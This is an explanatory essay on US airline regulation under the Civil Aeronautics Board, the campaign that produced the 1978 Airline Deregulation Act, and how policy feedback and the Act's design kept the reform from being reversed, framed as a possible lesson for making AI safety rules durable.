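# Airline deregulation as a reform that built its own defenders, and whether AI safety rules could do the same

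## Airline regulation before 1978, and why reforms often fail to last

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), an agency of five members appointed by the president, decided where US airlines flew and what they charged. The Airline Deregulation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 24 October 1978 (the 1978 Act), phased out the Board's powers over fares, routes and entry, and then the Board itself. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety. Economists and a few officials led the campaign for the Act, most of the large airlines opposed it, and no mass movement of passengers supported it. The law has still lasted for nearly half a century. Political scientists study it as a reform that produced its own defenders once it was in force, so it is of some interest to anyone writing rules that powerful firms may later want to undo, including safety rules for artificial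 intelligence.

### Who could fly where

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 came out of the Depression, when many airline executives preferred government coordination to what they called destructive competition. In *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, Borenstein and Rose (2014) describe the result as a success for the industry, because economic regulation (government control of prices, routes and entry) protected the firms under it. Sixteen airlines kept the right to fly their existing routes. These trunk airlines, which flew the major interstate routes, included American, United, Delta and Eastern.

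Before an interstate airline could carry passengers between two cities, it needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board granting it specific authority to serve each one, according to GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977), a study by Congress's auditing office. The certificate set a minimum level of service, and the airline could stop flying only if the Board agreed. The Board therefore controlled both entry and exit, and it determined whether airlines would compete on a route by choosing how many could serve it.

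The Board never let a new company into the trunk group. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, a think tank paper written while the rules were still in force, counts seventy-nine airlines that had applied for trunk authority since 1950. During and after the Second World War, the Board licensed "local service" airlines to connect smaller towns, but it kept them mostly on feeder routes where they would not compete with trunk airlines, and in 1978 they still carried less than 10 percent of domestic traffic. Mergers meanwhile cut the number of trunk airlines from sixteen to eleven, even though traffic had grown by roughly 14 to 16 percent a year since 1938.

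A trunk airline that wanted to enter another's route had to show in a formal hearing before the Board that it would not harm the airline already there. John Robson, who chaired the Board from 1975 to 1977, recalled in the magazine Regulation (1998) that the hearings were elaborate and their outcomes often predictable, and that Continental Airlines waited eight years for permission to fly between San Diego and Denver. Robson had started the move to deregulation and was defending his own record, and he described the San Diego case as the process at its worst. But market shares also suggest that routes were hard to enter. In 1958, according to Borenstein and Rose, a single airline had at least 90 percent of the traffic in twenty-three of the hundred largest city-pair markets, and two airlines together had that share in another fifty-seven.

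### How the Board set fares

The 1938 Act let the Board fix a minimum fare, a maximum fare or the exact fare. In practice it approved general increases when the airlines asked for them and usually refused discounts, on the ground that a discount hurt competitors or discriminated among passengers. It had no formal standard for a reasonable fare until the Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation, a proceeding in numbered phases that ran from 1970 to 1974. Out of it came a formula that tied the fare to distance. The Board built the formula on the costs of the industry as a whole, a 12 percent rate of return, and an assumed load factor of 55 percent. (The load factor is the share of available seats that paying passengers fill.)

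Because the Board based fares on an assumed load factor, an airline that filled fewer seats than assumed could not recover the cost through higher fares. For example, if a 100-seat flight costs $5,500 to run, including the allowed return, and the formula assumes 55 passengers, the fare is $100. An airline that fills only 50 seats needs $110 from each passenger, but the formula still yields $100, and the airline has to absorb the difference. The Board wanted this result because planes had been flying increasingly empty, and the cost of the empty seats had been raising fares.

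The formula left little room for cheaper tickets. Continental wanted to sell economy seats at 85 to 90 percent of the coach fare. The Board said the only significant difference between economy and coach was the free meal, so the economy fare could be at most $4 below coach, and no lower than coach on flights without a meal. Continental sued and lost. Judge Leventhal (1977), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Continental Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, set out the Board's reasoning. The Board held that past a certain size, an airline's cost per passenger stops falling, so the extra travelers a low fare attracts bring no savings. The airline would have to either buy more planes, which coach passengers would end up paying for, or fit the extra travelers into existing flights, which would make it harder for coach passengers to get a seat.

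Leventhal ruled only that a reasonable agency could hold this theory, not that it was true. He granted that Continental's fare would make flying affordable for less affluent people and that the airline was willing to bear the risk. But the 1938 law allowed the Board to set ground rules for price competition "so that one carrier does not imperil general industry performance." The hearings took place in 1971, and the court ruled in 1977.

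### Competition by schedule

Because the government fixed fares, airlines competed for passengers on whatever the Board didn't regulate, including meals, seat spacing, entertainment, flight attendants' uniforms, and the number of flights. Extra flights cost the most. Travelers preferred an airline with a flight at the right hour, and an airline with most of the flights on a route drew more than its proportional share of the passengers. Each airline therefore had a reason to add flights. But at a fixed fare, an extra flight mostly took passengers from competitors and attracted few people who would otherwise have stayed home. When every airline on a route added flights, none gained much on the others and all flew emptier planes.

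The law barred the Board from restricting schedules directly, though by 1973 the Board was approving agreements among airlines to limit capacity. But it also added to the industry's costs by refusing to let airlines with older, slower aircraft charge less than those with new ones, which pushed the whole industry to buy new aircraft sooner.

Raising fares did not restore profits for long. Higher fares made each passenger more valuable, so airlines added flights to compete for them, load factors dropped, and the average cost per passenger climbed toward the new fare. Economists came to call this the "ratchet effect," according to Borenstein and Rose. By the early 1970s the average load factor had fallen below 50 percent for the first time under the CAB. Airlines that flew only within California, which the CAB did not regulate, had filled more than 71 percent of their seats in the first half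 of the 1960s.

### Who gained and who paid

The established airlines, the large carriers that already held interstate routes under the CAB, earned only roughly normal returns on capital because they spent the margin from high fares on flights and aircraft. But regulation gave them security. No newcomer could enter the trunk group, no rival could undercut them, and the Board tended to award lucrative new routes to whichever airlines were financially weakest. That security was worth defending, perhaps especially for a firm with high costs and ordinary profits, which would have little to fall back on in a price war.

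Airline workers also gained from regulation. Estimates collected by Borenstein and Rose, based on changes in pay after 1978, put the gain at about 10 to 15 percent of wages. Some labor economists think this is too low, because unions and market structure changed little at first, so the early fall in wages would have reflected only part of the gain. Pilots seem to have gained the most. They negotiated pay and work rules that gave them a significant share of the extra productivity from larger, faster aircraft.

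Small cities benefited from cross-subsidy, in which the profit on one route covers the loss on another. The Board awarded profitable routes partly as a reward for serving unprofitable ones. Robson wrote in Regulation that it also kept fares on short trips low relative to their cost and let long-distance travelers make up the difference. The court record in the Continental case supports him on fares, since coach fares on long flights had brought in more revenue relative to cost than fares on short ones. Even so, airlines dropped many small and midsized communities in the last decade of regulation, with the Board's approval.

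Passengers paid higher fares, and some people who would have flown at a lower price stayed home. GAO estimated the overcharge by extending a study by the economist Theodore Keeler. It calculated what the trunk airlines would have had to charge from 1969 to 1974 if they had filled 60 percent of their seats, put more seats in each plane, used efficient aircraft intensively and earned an average corporate return. Actual fares were 52 percent higher than that in 1969, but the gap had narrowed to 22 percent by 1974. The difference amounted to between $1.4 billion and $1.8 billion a year, which GAO offered as an indication of magnitude. The low end drops to $0.5 billion if the calculation uses the roomier seating the airlines actually had. The lower fares would also have meant more crowded cabins and, on some routes, fewer flights.

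### Why the public should have lost

For 1974, GAO calculated a saving of 18 percent of the fare, or $9 on a $50 ticket. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with much to lose will out-organize a large public whose members each have little to gain. Lower fares would benefit every passenger, including those who had not lobbied for them, so each passenger did better to leave the lobbying to others. With $9 a trip at stake, hardly anyone would pay dues to a passengers' association or spend a week in Washington. Each trunk airline, however, had most of its business at stake, and there were only eleven of them, few enough for each to notice if another failed to do its part.

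People did sometimes protest. When the Board moved against promotional fares, young travelers sent it letters and petitions about fairness and education. But they were outside the formal proceedings where the decisions took shape, and the Board phased out the fares by 1974.

The same logic applies after the public wins a reform. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Patashnik (2008) studied what he calls general-interest reforms: large policy changes meant to benefit a broad public or make government more rational, usually at the expense of organized groups. Such a law may pass while public attention is high, but that attention fades, and the groups that lost still have lobbyists and reasons to use them. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), note that the direct beneficiaries rarely organize effectively, because each has too little at stake. By this reasoning,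 the airlines should have persuaded Congress within a few years to re-regulate the industry by restoring government control of fares, routes or entry.

The American system tends to make laws hard to change, which gives a reform some protection once it has passed. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Berry, Burden and Howell in which a federal spending program has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, roughly nine in ten survive the decade. But spending programs pay identifiable recipients who would miss the money, and general-interest reforms tend to lack such recipients. Opponents can also weaken a law without repealing it, by cutting its funding or adding exceptions until little of the original is left.

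### Policy feedback and dependence

To explain why some reforms escape this fate, political scientists look at policy feedback, the effect a policy has on its own later politics once it is in force. The idea goes back at least to 1935, when E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics." Paul Pierson, who gave the idea its most influential form in a 1993 essay, distinguished two ways it works.

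Resource effects come from what a policy hands out or takes away. Social Security gave older Americans income and free time, some of which they used for politics, and they became the most politically active age group in the country. Interpretive effects come from what people conclude from a policy, rightly or wrongly, about their own interests and about the government. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a 1988 law that added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The richest beneficiaries were to pay up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and support collapsed even among the poorer beneficiaries who stood to gain the most. Congress repealed the law by large margins about a year later.

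Feedback that weakens support for a policy over time is self-undermining. CAB regulation had both strengthened and weakened its own support. For forty years it had rewarded airlines that were good at hearings, and executives had built their companies around that skill. It had also given airlines fare increases that led to empty seats. Reformers in the 1970s therefore faced opponents who had adapted to the old policy and were protected by it, but were not getting rich from it.

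Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies, committees and favored groups through which opponents could win back what they lost, as when Congress abolished the CAB. They also give firms and groups a stake in the new arrangement. His contrasting case is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many special tax breaks to make the system simpler and more neutral. Congress did not change its rules for passing tax bills, lobbyists came back for new exceptions, and the code filled up with them again.

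This offers a way around Olson's problem that does not require passengers to organize. If some businesses depend on a reform for their income, they are few and have a lot at stake, so they can do the lobbying that also benefits the public. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that when reforms with widely spread benefits do gain strength, it is usually because institutions have changed to favor common interests or because resources flow to service providers, who then protect their "spoils."

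Policy feedback may be less reliable than it looks, because scholars have tended to study cases in which it occurred, as Patashnik and Zelizer acknowledge. Laws may also survive for simpler reasons. The political scientist David Mayhew lists several, including a law's initial support and whether times have changed, and he gives most weight to whether the policy seems to work. Low fares might have protected airline deregulation even if no firm had ever depended on it.

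To separate these possibilities it helps to say how invested a given firm is. Let a firm's dependence on a reform, D, be the share of its value that it would lose if the reform were repealed:

D = (value with the reform − value after repeal) / value with the reform

A firm worth $10 billion under the reform and $4 billion after repeal has D = (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6.

D is this report's own measure, not Patashnik's. A firm that could not exist without the reform has a D of 1, and a firm that would gain from repeal has a negative D. A firm's value after repeal can be observed only if repeal happens, so any figure for a real airline is an estimate based on its costs, its routes and the rules it would face. Because D is a proportion, a very large airline with a D of 0.1 can have more dollars at risk than a small one with a D close to 1, and more to spend on lobbyists, even though it would survive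 repeal.

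## How economists and a few officials won deregulation

The academic case against the Civil Aeronautics Board was nearly thirty years old when Congress acted on it. The economist Lucile Keyes criticized federal control of airline entry in 1949. Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, found proposals for major change as early as 1951, but wrote that the public and Congress had become interested only recently. Levine, a law professor, had worked at the Board as an attorney and later helped run it.

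In 1962 the economist Richard Caves looked for evidence that larger airlines had lower costs. If they did, free competition might leave only one airline, and the government would have a reason to control entry. Caves found no such evidence, according to *Air Transportation Deregulation*, a history by Bailey, an economist who joined the Board in 1977. That weakened the argument for controlling entry, but it didn't show what passengers would pay without the controls. To find that out, economists needed to study airlines whose fares the Board did not set.

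### The California and Texas airlines

The Board regulated interstate service, so it did not control airlines that flew only within one state. California and Texas each had big cities far enough apart for air travel. Levine (1965) and William Jordan (1970) treated the California airlines as a natural experiment, a comparison set up by circumstances rather than by a researcher. These airlines charged about half the regulated fare and filled more of their seats. After they entered the Los Angeles–San Francisco market, which people in the industry had considered fully developed, traffic there grew much faster than on similar regulated routes. The airlines were generally profitable, so they were not simply selling tickets below cost.

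Levine's lecture *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, printed in the spring of 1976, compared regulated and unregulated fares on the same routes. Bailey reports the fares from the 1975 Senate hearings, which compared two different routes.

| Routes compared | Date | Fare outside the Board's control | Fare under the Board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco, both fares | January 1976 | $22.50 | $44.00 | Levine |
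| Dallas–San Antonio, both fares | Early 1976 | $25, or $15 on nights and weekends | $37.00 | Levine |
| San Francisco–Los Angeles (338 miles) and Boston–Washington (399 miles) | 1974 | $18.75 | $41.67 | Bailey |

Critics of the comparison between California and the Northeast said the routes differed in ways that had nothing to do with regulation. The Senate staff checked the main objections. The two routes had similar traffic, with about 915,000 passengers in California and 981,000 between Boston and Washington. The Federal Aviation Administration presented data showing that the weather added no cost. The Boston–Washington route was 61 miles longer, but its fare per mile was also nearly twice as high, at 10.4 cents against 5.5. The Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, did its own study and could explain only about $6 of the $20 to $30 fare difference on most routes.

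More than half of the gap probably came from the number of people on each plane. American Airlines put 121 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 55 percent of them, or about 67 passengers. Pacific Southwest Airlines, the California airline in the comparison, put 158 seats in the same model and filled 60 percent, or about 95 passengers. If both flights cost the same to operate, spreading that cost over 95 passengers instead of 67 would cut a $41.67 fare to about $29. The shorter distance might take off another $4, which leaves roughly $6 for other savings. The California tickets were cheap partly because passengers accepted less comfort, a choice most travelers did not have under the Board.

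The same-route fares in Levine's lecture are harder to explain away because the weather and distance were identical. He also gave an example from a route the Board regulated, New York–San Juan. In 1956 the Board gave a permanent license for the route to Trans-Caribbean Airways, whose owner had good political connections, and fares immediately fell by half. But when World Airways applied in 1966 to fly coast to coast for $79, the Board put the application low on its list, then dismissed it under a rule that any application it had not heard within three years was moot. Levine, who worked at the Board at about that time, calculated with an airline economist that World would have earned 30 to 40 percent on its investment with only two-thirds to three-quarters of its seats full. World later applied again, offering $89 when the regular fare was $174.

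Jordan estimated that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board, which means regulated fares were about 47 to 89 percent higher than they needed to be. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, later put the excess at up to 50 to 100 percent. But he had only a few routes to work from, as the libertarian magazine Reason (1973) pointed out. Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, addressed this in 1972 with a model that calculated fares from an airline's costs. He used it to predict unregulated fares in thirty major markets around the country, and tested it against actual fares on the California routes. There was now good evidence that the Board kept fares too high, but much less agreement about how much too high. In his 1976 lecture, Levine reported estimates of the cost to the public that ranged from half a billion to three billion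 dollars a year.

George Douglas and James Miller (1974) found that airlines used their higher margins on long routes to add flights, which left the planes emptier. The margins were higher because new aircraft had cut the cost of long flights more than that of short ones, and the Board's fare formula had not kept up. An efficient system would have run fewer, fuller flights on long routes. Someone flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco for a morning meeting cares a great deal whether the plane leaves at 7:30 or 10:00, while someone flying to New York cares less and would more readily accept a fuller plane at a lower fare.

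### A subcommittee in need of a subject

Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, chaired a little-known subcommittee on administrative practice and procedure. In 1974 he asked Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later became a Supreme Court justice, to suggest work for it. Breyer (2009), in *Interview with Stephen Breyer*, recalled proposing several subjects, including illegal campaign contributions and some dull but uncontroversial procedural reforms. Airlines appealed to him because the Board's elaborate procedures led to higher prices. He thought deregulating trucking would save consumers more, but that the Teamsters union would make it much harder. Airlines came first largely for that reason, and because people found them interesting.

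Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada was a larger obstacle because his aviation subcommittee had authority over airline legislation, while Kennedy's panel could only examine the Board's procedures. Cannon also controlled the money for Senate investigations. Kennedy went to him for funding, and Cannon approved it. Breyer guessed that Cannon never read the memo describing what the hearings would cover.

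Hearings on charter fares gave Kennedy's staff some practice before the main hearings. In September 1974 the Department of Transportation called in the transatlantic charter airlines and urged them to raise their fares, which critics saw as a way to protect Pan American from cheaper competitors. Breyer went to the meeting and then persuaded Kennedy to hold two days of hearings that November. Freddie Laker, a British airline owner, testified that the government was protecting Pan American and TWA. The Justice Department then announced that the Ford administration opposed minimum charter fares, according to Martin's *Interviewer's Briefing Materials*, a timeline prepared for the Breyer interview.

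The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of Civil Aeronautics Board practices and procedures* (1975) records the main hearings, which opened on 6 February 1975, in 2,478 pages plus five volumes of appendices. Breyer organized the investigation around whether fares were too high, whether the Board had blocked entry, and whether reform would hurt small communities. His staff had found vivid complaints, such as a dog that came off a plane frozen, but he gave these one day and spent the rest on how the Board set fares and awarded routes. John Barnum, the acting secretary of transportation, was the lead witness. Breyer wanted reporters to see a Republican administration and a Democratic senator agree that the Board had a problem.

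Breyer remembered that the agreement between Ford and Kennedy made the front page of the *New York Times*, but the notes to *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (2020), an article in the Business History Review, list the *Times* report of 7 February on page 61. The subject reached the front page on 30 June, when the *Times* obtained a draft of the subcommittee's report, almost certainly from Breyer. Between those dates, the Board's enforcement chief killed himself and left a note accusing the chairman of cutting off inquiries into the airlines' political gifts, and the *Washington Post* ran the story on its front page. The fare comparisons probably persuaded other officials, but the scandal may have done as much as the comparisons to make the Board a public issue.

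### The Board changes sides

The Board also had critics on its own staff, some of them since the mid-1960s. According to Noll and Owen's *What Makes Reform Happen?*, the Board turned to these critics for advice when scholars, Congress and the courts all began to criticize it. John Robson became chairman in the spring of 1975. In June the Civil Aeronautics Board (1975) announced a review of its procedures to make decisions faster and cheaper. The Board's *Regulatory reform, report of C.A.B. special staff* (1975), also called the Pulsifer Report, appeared a month later. Noll and Owen describe it as a blueprint for the changes that followed.

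Even so, few people could have expected deregulation at this point. President Ford's bill of late 1975 was reportedly a weak compromise. In his 1976 lecture, Levine said he did not expect Congress to pass it, because the airlines, the aircraft manufacturers and the regulators all had too much at stake and opponents of deregulation chaired the important committees. He predicted the Board would become a little stricter about fare increases and a little more lenient about new service. He pointed out that United still flew to Elko and Ely, two small towns in Cannon's home state, because Cannon could make his wishes known to the Board.

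Robson testified for deregulation at Senator Cannon's hearings in 1976, and Martin credits him with helping to change Cannon's mind. By 1977 Cannon and Kennedy were sponsoring a bill together. Senator Daniel Inouye, who sat on Cannon's subcommittee, still preferred to keep the Board and improve it. He made that case to the pilots' union in May (Inouye 1977, *Floor Remarks on Airline Reform*).

Jimmy Carter had supported airline deregulation in his presidential campaign, and in 1977 he appointed Alfred Kahn to chair the Board. Kahn had written the leading academic work on the economics of regulation and was good with Congress and the press. Bailey joined the Board, Levine joined its senior staff, and a congressional aide, Philip Bakes, became its general counsel. They worked with Mary Schuman at the White House. According to University of Washington Libraries, she had also worked for Cannon's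 subcommittee. The push for deregulation depended on a few people who knew one another and could coordinate between the Board, the White House and Congress.

Kahn's Board made much use of the "show cause" order. An airline that wanted a route had previously needed to prove, in a long hearing, that the public required its service. With a show-cause order, the Board announced what it intended to do and asked the airlines to explain why it should not. This put the burden on whoever objected. Bailey describes how the Board used the method on both fares and entry:

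- On fares, it asked airlines to show cause why up to 35 percent of all fares should not be low enough to fill empty seats at off-peak times.
- On entry, it picked airports with too little service for their metropolitan area, such as Newark, Baltimore, Midway in Chicago and San Jose. It asked why any airline should not be free to fly any route to or from them.

The Board let fares fall before it let them rise, so that passengers would gain immediately and the airlines would fill empty seats. It chose airports where both the airlines and the local communities stood to benefit. Bailey writes that the purpose was to make Congress more comfortable with a bill. The discounts also made the old system harder to defend, because a cautious senator could no longer vote to restore it without taking something away from passengers, as had been possible before 1977. The established airlines could still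 ask Congress to keep the 1938 law, but it no longer gave them the protection that had made it worth keeping. Keeping the law would also have meant preserving the Board, whose own chairman was asking Congress to close it.

However, Kahn's decisions rested on the same broad discretion that earlier chairmen had used to keep fares up and competitors out. A different chairman might have reversed many of his decisions, so the reformers had good reason to want a statute.

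### Cargo first

Congress deregulated air cargo a year before it deregulated passenger service. In June 1976 Robson had proposed separating the two and removing all economic controls from cargo, which went further than either Kennedy's bill or Ford's. The cargo airlines badly wanted this. Federal Express operated under an exemption that limited each plane's payload to 7,500 pounds, while a small passenger jet could carry 40,000. In 1975 the Board refused to let it fly five larger aircraft, so it had to send several small planes at once on busy routes. The passenger airlines also carried freight, but they were concentrating on the passenger bill and took no position on cargo.

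When the combined bill stalled in 1977, Cannon introduced an amendment to deregulate cargo separately, and Carter signed it on 9 November. Freight service expanded sharply in the first year, and the chaos some people had predicted did not happen. Bailey believes this made the passenger bill much easier to pass.

The cargo law also allows a rough estimate of dependence, D, the share of a firm's value that it would lose if a reform were repealed. Shares in Flying Tiger, a cargo airline, rose from $11.13 in October 1977 to $16.38 in December, while an index of transportation stocks rose by 5.5 percent. If the shares had only kept pace with the index, they would have reached about $11.74. If the law accounts for the whole difference, D was (16.38 − 11.74) / 16.38, or about 0.28. This estimate would be too low if investors already expected the law in October, and too high if the company had other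 good news. Still, managers would take some trouble to protect a law worth about a quarter of their firm's value, and Flying Tiger's lawyers had worked closely with the congressional committees to get it passed.

### The vote

The Senate passed the passenger bill in April 1978 by 83 votes to 9, and the House passed its version in September by 363 to 8. No deregulation bill had reached the floor in 1976, so these margins reflect how far opinion had moved by 1978 more than how much support the idea had at the start.

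The 1978 Act let airlines enter some routes automatically and take up routes that other airlines had the right to fly but were not using. It also shifted the burden of proof in favor of new applicants, as Kennedy and Cannon had proposed in 1977. The Board was to lose its control of entry by the end of 1981 and of fares in 1983, and to be abolished in 1985. The Act kept subsidies for service to small towns, which Levine regarded as a deliberate concession to get the rest of the bill passed.

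### Why did it pass?

Most theories of regulation in the 1970s predicted that nothing like the 1978 Act would happen. George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulated industries capture the agencies that oversee them and use those agencies to keep out competitors. Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976 to account for politicians' need to satisfy other groups too, such as consumers. An agency had no obvious reason to give up its power in either version.

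The political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) that ideas were decisive. Economists supplied the arguments, politicians took them up through hearings, and reform-minded officials put them into practice before Congress legislated. The history supports them. Economists did the research before politicians took up the issue, Kahn's experiments preceded the final votes, and the strongest organized interests lost. But Levine published his California study in 1965, and it changed very little for nearly a decade. Ideas can explain why the reform brought free entry and open pricing instead of, say, tighter limits on airline profits, but they are less good at explaining why it happened in the late 1970s.

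In *What caused airline deregulation*, McDonnell traces the timing of deregulation to the airlines' finances. By the early 1970s, recession, fuel prices, inflation and competition in flights and amenities had pushed airlines' returns below the Board's target and below those of manufacturing. The low returns also threatened the cross-subsidy that paid for service to small towns. The Board responded with open protectionism, refusing even to process applications from new airlines and regulating how much meat an airline could put in a sandwich. Drawing on the political scientist Barry Weingast, McDonnell argues that Congress leaves a captured agency alone only while the arrangement satisfies voters and interest groups, so once the Board became an embarrassment, a politician could gain by investigating it.

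This explanation fits the dates better than the ideas account, though McDonnell does not claim that it replaces that account. Even if regulation was no longer profitable, the airlines fought hard to keep it, perhaps because it still protected them from failure, as the last section described. Low profits may have reduced what the airlines were willing to spend on the fight, but they can't explain why Congress abolished the Board when it could have given the airlines higher fares or adopted the modest reforms that Inouye wanted.

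Cargo and passenger deregulation started out in the same bill. Organized firms wanted cargo deregulation, nobody fought it, and it passed as soon as Cannon separated it from the passenger provisions. The passenger bill faced organized opposition and took another year. Interest groups clearly affected the timing, but the passenger bill still passed, which a theory based on interest groups alone would not predict.

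Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, suggested a simpler explanation, that Congress had been trying to serve the public all along. In his account, Congress misjudged airline markets in 1938, with the Depression fresh in mind, and corrected the mistake in 1978. He listed facts that are hard to explain with capture theories, including the industry's strenuous opposition and the Board's support for its own abolition. Saying that Kahn's team were unusual regulators would not help those theories much, because Robson was a practicing lawyer with a fairly typical background, and the career staff also came to support deregulation. Levine gave particular weight to Cannon, who was skeptical at first but later helped steer the bill through. He also thought the California and Texas examples were probably indispensable, because passengers could see the Board's good service but not the people its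 fares kept from flying.

Levine had helped run the reform, so he had some reason to find public-spirited motives behind it. He proposed that Congress could not maintain regulation that was inefficient and helped no deserving group, yet Congress kept the Board for forty years, including decades after economists began to criticize its regulation. His theory needs to explain why such mistakes last so long and what finally exposes them. His own earlier lecture, in 1976, blamed organized interests for the survival of regulation, which seems to supply part of the explanation. If his later view is right, though, the reform could have survived after 1978 because it worked, without any firm needing to defend it.

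*The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* traces deregulation partly to a political source that the economists tend to leave out, the left of the 1960s, whose writers distrusted large bureaucracies and saw regulatory agencies as partners of big business. The historian Gabriel Kolko had argued this about the railroads in 1965. In 1973 Ralph Nader's consumer organization published *The Monopoly Makers*, which included a chapter on the Board. Kahn and Breyer both cited Kolko and Nader in their academic work. This connection helps explain why a liberal senator would lead an attack on a New Deal agency, and why he and a Republican president could want the same thing for different reasons. It explains the result less well, because footnotes show what Kahn and Breyer had read, not what persuaded them, and a general dislike of bureaucracy gave no particular reason to start with airlines.

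The accounts are more compatible than their authors sometimes suggest. Falling profits and a clumsy Board made the old system vulnerable, and because both left and right distrusted regulators, politicians could safely attack it. The research gave them an alternative they could point to in California. Even so, the bill might well have stalled again without Kahn's decisions at the Board.

### How far there was no mass movement

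Passengers did not march or strike for lower fares. Derthick and Quirk wrote that deregulation was not, strictly speaking, "a mass issue." When Kennedy took his hearings to Boston, the protesters who came into the room had organized against school busing, not air fares. One woman shouted that she had never been able to fly, and Kennedy answered that this was why he was holding the hearing.

Still, public support for reform extended beyond a few economists. Inflation was high and wage and price controls had failed, so a policy that promised lower prices at no cost to the budget appealed to almost any politician. Breyer recalled Kennedy saying that Carter's speeches about too much government were getting a very good response. Consumer groups supported reform, and Nader's name helped. Breyer also recalled that unions were among the Board's critics, though Bailey lists the airlines' unionized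 employees among the main opponents of reform. In Kennedy, Casey and colleagues (1977), a published debate that included the heads of three airlines, Kennedy claimed support from both parties and from parts of the industry.

Noll and Owen argue that a politician who attacks a captured agency can bring together the people it has harmed without them having to organize. That is probably the best description of the public's part in 1975. It avoids Mancur Olson's problem for as long as the politician stays interested, but Kennedy had other issues to turn to. Passengers had no organization of their own to take over from him, and there was not yet a large group of airlines to do so. Levine notes that when Congress ended control of entry, no one clearly knew which firms would gain. Some of the firms that would come to depend on the 1978 Act did not yet exist, and most of the large existing airlines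 expected to lose by it.

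## How the 1978 Act removed the means of reversing it

The airlines that lost in Congress in 1978 might still have hoped to win at the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Board had five members, so a president who disliked deregulation needed to appoint only three who agreed, and under the 1938 law those three would have had the powers they needed. Congress had wanted to avoid destructive competition, and Borenstein and Rose point out that the Board took this to mean keeping out new trunk airlines. A later Board could have returned to that reading. It could also have withdrawn discounts it had started to allow, such as American Airlines' fare cuts of up to 45 percent, which the Library of Congress (2022) describes as a market test.

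Congress removed this possibility in stages. The dates below come from the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* and a follow-up law, the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984*.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 24 October 1978 | Opponents of a new route had to prove that it was against the public interest. Airlines could claim unused routes. States lost power over fares, routes and services. |
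| January of 1979, 1980 and 1981 | Each airline could apply to add one route automatically. |
| 31 December 1981 | The Board's control of domestic routes ended. |
| 1 January 1983 | The Board's control of domestic fares ended. |
| 1 January 1984 | The Board's report on whether it should continue was due. |
| 1 January 1985 | The Board closed, and its remaining duties moved to other departments. |
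| 1 January 1989 | The Department of Transportation's power to approve domestic airline mergers ended. |

### Routes and fares

Under the Act, an airline no longer had to prove that the public required a new domestic route. The route only had to be consistent with the public interest, and anyone who opposed it had to prove that it wasn't. The Act also gave the Board 90 days to start work on an application or reject it on the merits. A hearing had to produce a first decision within 150 days, and the Board then had 90 days to make it final. If the Board did nothing in that time, the first decision on a domestic route took effect. The process could therefore take about eleven months, whereas Continental had once waited eight years. The Board could no longer let an application go stale, as it had done with World Airways.

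Airlines could get unused routes even faster. A route counted as unused if the airline holding it had failed to fly five round trips a week for at least 13 weeks out of 26. If no more than one other airline was serving the route, the Board had to give it to the first qualified applicant within 15 days. The airline holding the route could block a rival by promising, before the rival applied, to start flying within 30 days.

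This first-come rule set off a rush in October 1978. More than a thousand routes were available, according to a reference article from EBSCO. Braniff, an established airline based in Texas, applied for more than six hundred, most of them outside its usual territory. An airline that won an unused route had 45 days to begin service or lose it, so one that won many routes needed planes and crews almost immediately. Braniff stopped flying in 1982. According to the article, Braniff's problems began with this expansion, though fares and fuel prices seem to have played a part too.

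Automatic entry opened fewer routes. Each airline could choose one route a year, and the Board had to approve it within 60 days unless the airline was unfit to fly it. Each airline could also protect one of its own routes from this kind of entry. The eleven trunk airlines could have added at most 33 routes this way in three years. But the program was also open to airlines that flew within a single state, if they had offered more than 100 million seat-miles the year before. Pacific Southwest could have qualified with about five one-way flights a day between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Keller (2019), in *40 years of airline deregulation*, counts the freedom of such airlines to cross state lines among the Act's major changes.

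The Board kept one way to limit automatic entry. It could narrow the program by emergency rule if it found substantial harm to the national system or to service in smaller towns, and courts had to accept its findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. A majority hostile to deregulation might have used this power to restrict entry, but only until the end of 1981. After that, an airline still had to show that it was fit to operate, but the Board could not consider whether a route needed another airline.

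Congress first set a range within which the Board could not interfere with fares. The range was based on each route's fare on 1 July 1977, which the Board adjusted at least twice a year for changes in the industry's costs. An airline could charge up to 50 percent less than this standard fare unless the Board found the lower fare predatory. From July 1979, it could usually charge up to 5 percent more if it carried less than 70 percent of the route's passengers. The Board could still reject fares outside the range until its control of fares ended in 1983.

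The Act also barred the Board from approving any more agreements to limit capacity, or any agreement among airlines to fix fares.

### Keeping the states out

Some states regulated the airlines that flew within their borders. If the federal government had only withdrawn, a state could have set fares on local flights or required airlines to serve its small towns. Congress ruled this out in section 4 of the Act. No state or local government may "enact or enforce any law, rule, regulation, standard, or other provision" with the force of law "relating to rates, routes, or services of any air carrier" that has federal authority to fly between states. Congress exempted most flights within Alaska and let states and cities keep their powers as airport owners.

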